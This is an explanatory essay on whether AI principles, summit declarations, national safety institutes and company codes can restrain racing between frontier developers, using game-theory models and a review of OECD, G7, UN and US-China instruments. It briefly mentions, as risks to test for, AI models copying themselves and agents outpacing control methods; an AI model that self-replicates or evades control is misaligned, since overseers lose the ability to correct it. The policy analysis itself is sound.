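# Can AI principles, national oversight bodies and industry codes restrain competition between AI developers?

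## Why rival AI developers find it hard to slow down, and what an agreement would need to change that

Since 2019, governments and companies have tried to steer the development of artificial intelligence mostly through agreements that carry no penalty. Some are international principles, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries (including China and the United States) and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks. Others work through national oversight bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests new models with the companies' permission and has no power to stop a release. Companies also write their own industry codes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to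 add safeguards as its models became more dangerous.

AI principles, national oversight bodies and industry codes all have to work among rivals. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, compete with one another. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others, several of them Chinese. States compete too, above all the United States and China. Each contest has its own incentives, but the two overlap, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. A government that fears falling behind another country has a reason to hurry its own companies along.

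Many of the people developing AI say they would like to go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he answered, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The standard explanation for why developers don't slow down holds even if all these people are sincere.

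### When shipping always pays

In a collective action problem, each party does better by not holding back, though all would be better off if all held back. Suppose a developer and its rival have each finished a powerful model whose safeguards aren't ready. Each must choose whether to wait for the safeguards or ship now, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is, counting profit, reputation and the risk of an accident. The developer's payoff comes first, the rival's second.

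| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer ships** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model, two developers each choose whether to ship or wait. If its rival waits, a developer gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If its rival ships, it gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. Each developer does better by shipping whatever its rival does, so both ship and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to wait doesn't solve the problem, even if both sides promise in good faith and believe each other, because a developer that is certain its rival will wait still gets more by shipping. Anthropic has used reasoning of this kind to explain what it will and won't promise to do alone.

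Shipping beats waiting by exactly 1 in both columns, so an expected penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice in both. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that a breach comes to light. If that chance is one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, and if it is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10. Losing customers or a government contract could serve as the penalty instead of a court ruling or a fine, if the loss were large enough and likely enough.

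Repetition can also supply a penalty. If the developers face the same choice with every new model, each can respond to a single breach by shipping early from then on. A developer that breaks the agreement then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as each developer values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Developers will value the next round less if the current one might be the last, which is the concern Abraham and colleagues raise. In their model, the game ends with the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, so there is no later round in which to punish a breach.

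The 4 in the table is based on the assumption, which could be wrong, that going first brings a real advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that such an advantage leads firms to release too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience at the rival's expense.

### When information can be enough

A developer might put the payoff of shipping alone at 2.5 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, if it thought a rushed release had a fair chance of causing a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else.

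| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Developer ships** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each developer does best by doing the same as its rival, so its choice depends on whether it expects the rival to wait or ship. If p is the probability that the rival waits, the expected value of waiting is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and the expected value of shipping is 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, and waiting is better when p is higher.

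That calculation includes no penalty, so trustworthy information can be enough by itself. But it has to raise a developer's confidence that its rival will wait above even odds. A developer with no idea what its rival intends might assume even odds, which make shipping worth 2.25 and waiting only 2. Two developers who would both much rather wait can therefore still both ship, because neither is sure enough that the other will wait.

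Which of the two games applies depends on how the private gain from going first compares with the shared danger. Abraham and colleagues give a condition for two countries racing to AGI. Let A be the value of getting there first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a cautious country beats one that rushes (less than 1/2), and c the harm to each country if either rushes. A country that rushes alone raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 − x, so it gains (1/2 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, both countries being cautious is as stable as both rushing. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2.

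A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts the same idea in terms of the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game once that probability passes 10 per cent. In an assurance game, the post argues, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and "the hard part is verification and assurance." (Whether the real race resembles either game is a matter of dispute.)

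When the danger from racing is neither low nor high, rival developers may settle into either racing or restraint, and this middle range can be wide. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading model runs ahead of safety, the more likely a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low enough, the firms race, and no equilibrium of the main type studied keeps both at the pace of safety. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the firms can get stuck in the worse one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a quite different game with the same three ranges. If a developer that cuts corners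 has less than about a 52 per cent chance of losing everything, only mutual corner-cutting is stable; above about 92 per cent, only mutual safety is. These percentages depend on that experiment's payoffs and shouldn't be applied to real companies.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay, because the rival keeps its newest models inside the company for a while. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In much of the middle band of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay stays within a certain limit. When danger is low, restraint fails even if the delay is very short, and when danger is high, it survives a delay of any length. Better monitoring therefore matters a great deal in much of the middle band, but hardly at all when danger is low or high.

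In the model in their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each firm is unsure whether its rival is the sort that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

### A third developer

Suppose two developers sign an agreement to wait, and a third, equally capable, stays out and releases early. Assume that a single early release hurts every developer that waits. A developer that waits gets a payoff of 3 if everyone else waits too, and 1 otherwise. A developer that releases early alongside at least one other gets 2.

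In the prisoner's dilemma, an expected penalty of 1.5 for shipping leaves each of the two signatories with 0.5 if it ships (2 less the penalty) and 1 if it waits. Both therefore wait as agreed, but each earns 1, when it would have earned 2 with no agreement. If they are free to leave, they will, and developers who foresee this won't sign in the first place. A penalty that works on members is therefore of little use in a voluntary agreement that a serious rival has declined to join.

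An outsider undermines an agreement sooner in the assurance game. Each developer needs a probability of at least two thirds that all the others will wait, and an outsider that is sure to ship reduces that probability to zero, even if the signatories trust each other completely. An outsider that might ship also lowers it. If a developer has two rivals and treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 82 per cent sure that each will wait. With four rivals, it must be about 90 per cent sure of each.

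The damage an outsider does depends on how far its model lags behind the members' models. Suppose it is two years behind, and its release lowers the payoff of waiting only from 3 to 2.8. In the assurance game, waiting is still better than breaking ranks, which has a payoff of 2.5. An agreement therefore needs to include only the companies whose releases would change what the members want to do.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

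*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in a journal in 2016, is the best-known formal treatment of such races. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skimping on safety. The model also includes enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

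The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, except when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own strength. At µ = 4 and an enmity of one half, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. In the five-team race where no team knows any team's strength, even its own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20.

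A more recent model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the worry about the number of firms. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI is, on average, a loss for the firm that gets there.

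Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result they call surprising. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes more risks when the second-placed team is close behind. A later journal article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualifies this finding with a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. In that model, revealing capabilities may lead states to relax if they find they are far apart, or to compete harder if they find they are close.

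This seems to contradict the assurance game, where information is the cure. I don't think it does, because the information is about different things.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable a rival is, whereas developers in the assurance game need to learn whether a rival is keeping its commitments. In practice, an inspector can have trouble checking a developer's compliance without also learning about its capabilities, so it matters who sees the results as well as who carries out the inspection.

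### From payoffs to cooperation

The teams in that model can't make agreements. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, started from the same race to the bottom and asked what would make an agreement hold. They observed that other industries also reward speed, yet drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, most likely because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. They expected those pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators would need to understand the technology in detail.

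Their test for cooperation is the calculation above in general form. A developer cooperates if the expected value of doing so, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate, exceeds the expected value of defecting. Five things help:

- more trust that the other side will cooperate
- a larger gain when both cooperate
- a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone
- a smaller prize for exploiting a rival that cooperates
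- a worse outcome when nobody cooperates

Trust and better payoffs can substitute for one another. In the assurance game, raising the payoff of waiting alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the trust a developer needs from two thirds to one half. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on dangerous technology races, describes a bargain that changes the payoffs in roughly this way. The trailing competitor gives up work on one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares technical knowledge of other kinds.

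Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals' interests, doing research jointly, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding high standards. Principles, testing bodies and company codes seem to fit these recommendations. The researchers admit, however, that their model is too simple, because real cooperation comes in degrees and companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement.

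### Four tests for an agreement

The games suggest four questions to ask of any instrument that is supposed to restrain rivals.

A promise needs to be *specific* about what a developer must do and when. The tables assume that everyone can tell whether a developer is waiting or shipping. Real promises can be less clear. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The wording that Askell and colleagues quote leaves somebody to decide which projects are value-aligned and how close is close enough.

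*Observability* is whether anyone outside a company can see it breach the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harder a breach is to detect, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In the assurance game, companies can trust each other to comply because they can see whether the others do. A public release is easy to see. Training runs and models used only inside a company are much harder to see, so checking a promise about them requires inspectors or staff who are free to speak.

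The test of *consequence* is whether a developer loses more than it gains by breaking the agreement. Voluntary commitments look bound to fail this test, because they are public promises that no law requires and no authority can penalise a company for breaking. Customers, investors and employees can still penalise the company, though. And in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to keep to the agreement as long as the others do, it can hold with no penalty at all. Failing this test therefore defeats an agreement only if developers are strongly tempted to break it first.

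An agreement would need to cover every rival whose choices affect what the others do. For a code among American companies, those rivals may include Chinese companies.

### Three meanings of "effective"

People who disagree about whether these instruments work often mean different things by "work". They may mean that developers keep their promises, that safety practice improves (through more testing, say, or better protection against model theft), or that development slows, so that a developer trains or releases a model later than it otherwise would have.

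An AI developer can keep its commitments, improve its safeguards or slow down without doing the other two. A company that promises to publish a safety report with each model can keep that promise for years without delaying a launch. A company that misses its own deadline for better security may still be more secure than it would have been without one. Better safeguards can even speed up releases, if they let a company release a model it would otherwise have held back.

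By cooperation, Askell and colleagues meant that companies keep investing an acceptable amount in responsible development, and they warned against confusing this with an end to competition. Companies can agree not to compete on safety while still competing on everything else. The two aims may even be different games in game-theory terms. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing how AI models behave, pairs races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. If that pairing is right, an agreement that provides good information but no penalties could spread better testing through the industry without slowing the race.

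## International principles and summit declarations

Governments write most international AI principles for one another, so the principles affect developers only indirectly, if at all. A country that adheres to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, commits to promoting them and following them in its own policies, but companies such as OpenAI and Google make no such commitment. The principles can affect how a company builds a model or when it releases one only after a government turns them into, for example, a law or a condition in a contract.

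International AI principles could influence AI development in several ways. Countries that share a definition of an AI system can write compatible rules. A government can put the principles into a national strategy, which directs money and officials. States or companies can report on what they have done, so outsiders can compare them. Legislators can turn the nonbinding wording into law years later. Of these, only reporting gives rivals much information about each other. Developers in an assurance game need that information to trust one another to wait.

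### What states have signed up to

In May 2019, the OECD became the first group of governments to adopt AI principles. Five principles apply to anyone who develops or runs AI. Under them, AI should benefit people widely, respect human rights and fairness, be explainable, be safe and secure, and have someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations to governments cover areas such as research funding and skills.

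Under the OECD's safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The OECD hasn't defined an unreasonable risk or made anyone responsible for judging one, so a developer can accept the principle and still rush a system to release.

The principles nevertheless spread quickly. In June 2019, according to the OECD, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from them. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles more broadly in May 2024, after reviewing how countries were using them. One addition is that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The review improved the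 wording, but countries face no penalty for ignoring it.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a much longer Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted. The United States was not a member at the time; it rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO asks members to report on their progress every four years and offers a questionnaire for assessing their own laws and institutions. Some provisions are quite specific, such as the one against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted the Recommendation and has continued to run one of the largest surveillance systems in the world.

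It is hard to tell how far either text has shaped national strategies. The OECD's online observatory lists more than 1,000 AI policies from about 70 jurisdictions, many of which echo the OECD principles. But Canada and China both published national AI strategies in 2017, two years before the OECD adopted its principles, and governments had many other reasons to want a strategy.

### Companies reporting on themselves

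The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, addressed companies directly in its Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that build advanced AI, including testing models before and after release, publishing what the models can and can't do, protecting them from theft, and labelling AI-made content. The dangers to test for include models helping with biological weapons and models copying themselves.

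Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". This is closer to an instruction to hold back than anything in the OECD or UNESCO texts, but each company decides how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

The code had no follow-up mechanism for its first 16 months, until the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025 at the G7's request. A company answers questions about its practices under seven headings, from risk evaluation to safety research, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name. The OECD warns readers that it does not review or verify the answers.

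By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list held 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both 2025 and 2026. Those 16 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea. Google is probably among them too, since it reported in 2025 and one American entry for 2026 is unnamed. Amazon reported only in 2025. Meta, Apple and xAI have never reported, and neither has any Chinese company.

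The reports mostly describe methods. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reviews the first 19, in which every organisation described several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments and monitoring of models in use. Many used AI tools to test other AI systems, and some brought in outside auditors. Companies that sell to consumers often published detailed documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to share such information privately with clients. Disclosure about training data was patchy. A few big technology companies led the use of watermarks and other technical ways to mark AI-made content.

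Participants told the OECD that writing the report had helped them coordinate internally and clarify responsibilities. This is some evidence of better safety practice, though it comes from volunteers describing their own experience. The framework is less useful for judging whether a rival would delay a release, since none of its seven headings covers release timing.

A second version of the framework, from May 2026, is simpler and designed particularly for small and medium-sized companies. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to submit a report using it. The OECD named 55 of them and encouraged them to report by 1 September. By the end of November, about 20 of the 55 had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that did not. Organisations that broke the promise faced no penalty, although anyone can identify them by comparing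 the two lists.

The newcomers include a Paris transport operator and several small French software firms. They may well learn something from taking part, but they aren't in the AI race. The framework also has little political support. When G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined them for lunch, but the leaders' final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

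### A binding treaty that binds nobody yet

Principles aren't law, so a treaty may be more effective. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first international AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The treaty's 21 signatories between them cover every G7 country, but the Council of Europe records only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty needs five to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

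The treaty is not in force, and its exemptions would limit its reach even if it were. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

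That last exemption covers most of what frontier developers compete over. A company could train a much more capable model and use the months before release to extend its lead, and in most cases the treaty would not apply. Enforcement is also weak, since the parties report to a conference of their own representatives and there are no fines and no court. The treaty was therefore never likely to slow developers down. It was mainly meant to protect people whom AI systems might harm, such as someone refused a benefit by an algorithm, and it could be valuable to them.

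### Do principles change decisions?

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. Five themes appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No theme appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often gave it different meanings and recommended different ways to act on it.

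Jobin and colleagues sorted the principles under 11 themes, none of which is about how fast to build AI. One of the guidelines they analysed, the Asilomar principles, does deal with racing. These principles came out of a 2017 conference in California and include a call for teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both signed them, but the two companies have been racing each other for most of the time since.

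Principles rarely come with any means of enforcement. In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Gutierrez and Marchant collected 634 programmes of soft law, meaning written norms that no court can enforce. Only about three in ten had any publicly known mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. Even that share includes internal mechanisms, such as a committee that checks its own colleagues' work.

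Principles might still work without enforcement if people chose to follow them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether seeing the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, affected people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision, and showed the code to only some participants beforehand. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the students' or the professionals' answers on any scenario.

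With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also tested a single reading of a document, and no one expects a professional ethic to form that way. An engineer's answer to an imaginary dilemma is also quite different from a board's decision about a launch. Still, the participants had nothing to lose by giving the ethical answer. If a code has no visible effect on them, there isn't much reason to expect it to affect a board that may have billions of dollars at stake.

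In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt argues that principles are less likely to work in AI than in medicine, where a short list of them has had real influence. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty to put it first. They belong to an old profession with its own norms, have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licence or be taken to court. AI developers have none of this to the same degree. A developer's first legal duty is usually to its employer or shareholders, and nobody needs a licence to train a model. If Mittelstadt is right, agreement on high-level principles may even mislead, because it hides disagreements that emerge as soon as someone has to act on the principles.

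The word "alone" in that title matters, however, because principles can take effect through legislation without changing anyone's character. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence that legislators borrow from principles. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. The OECD updated its definition in November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the Act, and the final law follows the OECD's wording closely. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Council of Europe's treaty has nearly the same definition, and Colorado and California have passed laws with similar ones.

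The shared definition of AI is useful because a company that sells in several countries can work out once whether its product counts as AI, and regulators can exchange findings more easily. But legislators would have needed some definition anyway, and the one they borrowed determines which systems a law covers, not how strict the law is. It also doesn't single out the systems that worry people most, since it covers many spam filters as well as the latest Claude. To identify the most capable models, the EU had to add its own test, based on how much computation was used to train them.

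### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 were supposed to deal with the most capable models. Each produced a declaration, and the list of supporters changed every time.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | US | China | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To study the risks of the most capable models together and meet again |
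| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To work out thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Yes | Yes | To support voluntary projects for sharing AI's benefits |

The Bletchley summit's most lasting product was a shared body of evidence, the international scientific report on AI safety. The UK government commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. If such a report persuaded rivals that rushing is very dangerous, it could in theory turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer would prefer to hold back as long as the others did. But several heads of AI companies already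 say the danger is grave, and they are still racing.

The Seoul statement came closest to setting a rule. Ministers agreed to identify the points at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. At the same summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds of their own. China attended but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

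The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the governments that had promised them in Seoul faced no penalty for arriving without them. The declaration was mostly about access, jobs, the environment and the public interest, with safety as one aim among many. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States refused to sign. Britain, which had started the summit series, also refused, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

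The United States and China both returned as signatories in New Delhi, and the list of signatories grew. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration's seven themes, listed in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), include wider access to AI, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted AI. The signatories called this last theme "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits".

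That phrase shows how much governments' reasons for wanting safety had changed since Bletchley, where they feared that AI might cause a catastrophe. In New Delhi they wanted safety because people who trust AI will use more of it. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the summit a welcome "decisive shift" away from "theoretical hazards".

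The shift happened partly because more countries took part in the summits. Most of the newer signatories have no frontier developer to restrain, and they worry about missing out on the technology. A declaration that nearly everyone can sign will tend to be about sharing AI's benefits, because that is what most of them want. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 also mattered, and it's hard to say how much of the shift would have happened without it.

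### The United Nations

The UN's consultations support the same conclusion. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

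The panel has 40 members and two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report, published that same month, the panel warned that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do, and that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. "We can no longer say we did not know," said António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, according to UN News (2026). The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel plans to publish shorter papers next, including one on how well different instruments for governing AI work.

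The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue's mandate runs only to a second session, in New York in May 2027. Some experts who discussed the Geneva meeting with Tanner and colleagues thought it was a good start, particularly for poorer countries, which had rarely had a say before. Others found it abstract. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and growth.

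Universal membership also matters less for AI than for climate policy, for example. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The other 191 member states share the remaining tenth, so a limit agreed by all of them but not by the United States or China would leave competition largely unchanged.

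China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, have each been gathering partners. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. A few weeks earlier, Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI, had reached 24 signatories.

### Talks between the United States and China

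An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover nine tenths of that computing power. Officials from the two governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xi and Donald Trump went further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments announced the agreement, the Chinese side through Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. ("Super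 intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) By early November, the plan was for the dialogue to cover methods of testing models too, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch major military action by itself. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither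 side has explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his view, American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the week of the summit, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in other countries.

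The talks can still be useful. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 made an accidental war less likely, although it didn't limit missiles. The two countries first agreed to limit their missiles nine years later, in 1972. An AI incident channel might similarly stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Nine years is a very long time in AI, though, so limits that took that long to agree might come too late.

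### How the texts do on the four tests

| | Specificity | Observability | Consequence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and UNESCO texts | Mostly broad aims | Policies are public, their effects much less so | None | Most states, but no companies |
| G7 code and reports | 11 actions, no thresholds | Only what companies choose to report | Bad publicity at most | No Meta, xAI or Chinese company |
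| Council of Europe treaty | States choose how to treat companies | States report to one another | Legal duty, but no court or fines | Not yet in force |
| Summit declarations | A target date in Seoul, otherwise little | Missed targets are easy to see | None for missing the Seoul target | Both the US and China in 2023 and 2026 only |
| US–China agreements | No published triggers or definitions | No published means of checking | Diplomatic cost only | The two leading states |

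If competition between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma, these texts would not restrain it, because the consequence column shows no penalty anywhere near the gain from shipping first. If it is an assurance game, the G7 reports and the US–China dialogue could each supply some of the confidence that rivals need in each other's restraint. The G7 framework has a working method of disclosure but does not include all the competitors, while the dialogue includes the right two countries but so far has no published way for either to check on the other.

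If the two governments share methods for testing dangerous capabilities, they will also have to be careful about what else they reveal. A common test would help each side judge the risk from its own models, but exchanging the results would show each side how close the other is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that sees a close rival takes less care.

These principles and declarations could slow AI development only if someone promised to slow down. The Hiroshima code's sentence on substantial risks comes closest to such a promise, but it leaves the judgement to the company. The Seoul thresholds might have become the basis for one, but governments didn't produce them in time for the Paris summit, and by New Delhi the summits had turned to other topics.

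## National AI safety institutes and their international network

A few governments kept testing AI models for dangerous capabilities while the summits moved on to other topics. In the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most of these institutes, including Britain's, can't block a model's release, and several have since been renamed.

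Institutes could affect the race through what they learn from testing models. A developer has little reason to believe a rival's promise to wait, but it might believe a government tester that has examined the rival's unreleased model and has no model of its own to sell.

### What an institute can do

| | Example | Can it demand a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
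| Regulator | EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, within the EU |
| Standards body | NIST, in the United States | No | No |
| Private evaluator | METR, a non-profit | No | No |

National AI safety institutes can access an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. By contrast, under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information about a model, evaluate it, order it off the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

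Private evaluators also have to ask developers for access, and developers choose which of them get it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick. This is slightly unfair to the institutes, which are funded by taxpayers and don't depend on developers for business, though they do need developers' cooperation.

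Standards bodies publish measurement methods that others may choose to use. The American AI safety institute is part of one such body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also has a separate platform for grading AI models in selected areas, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

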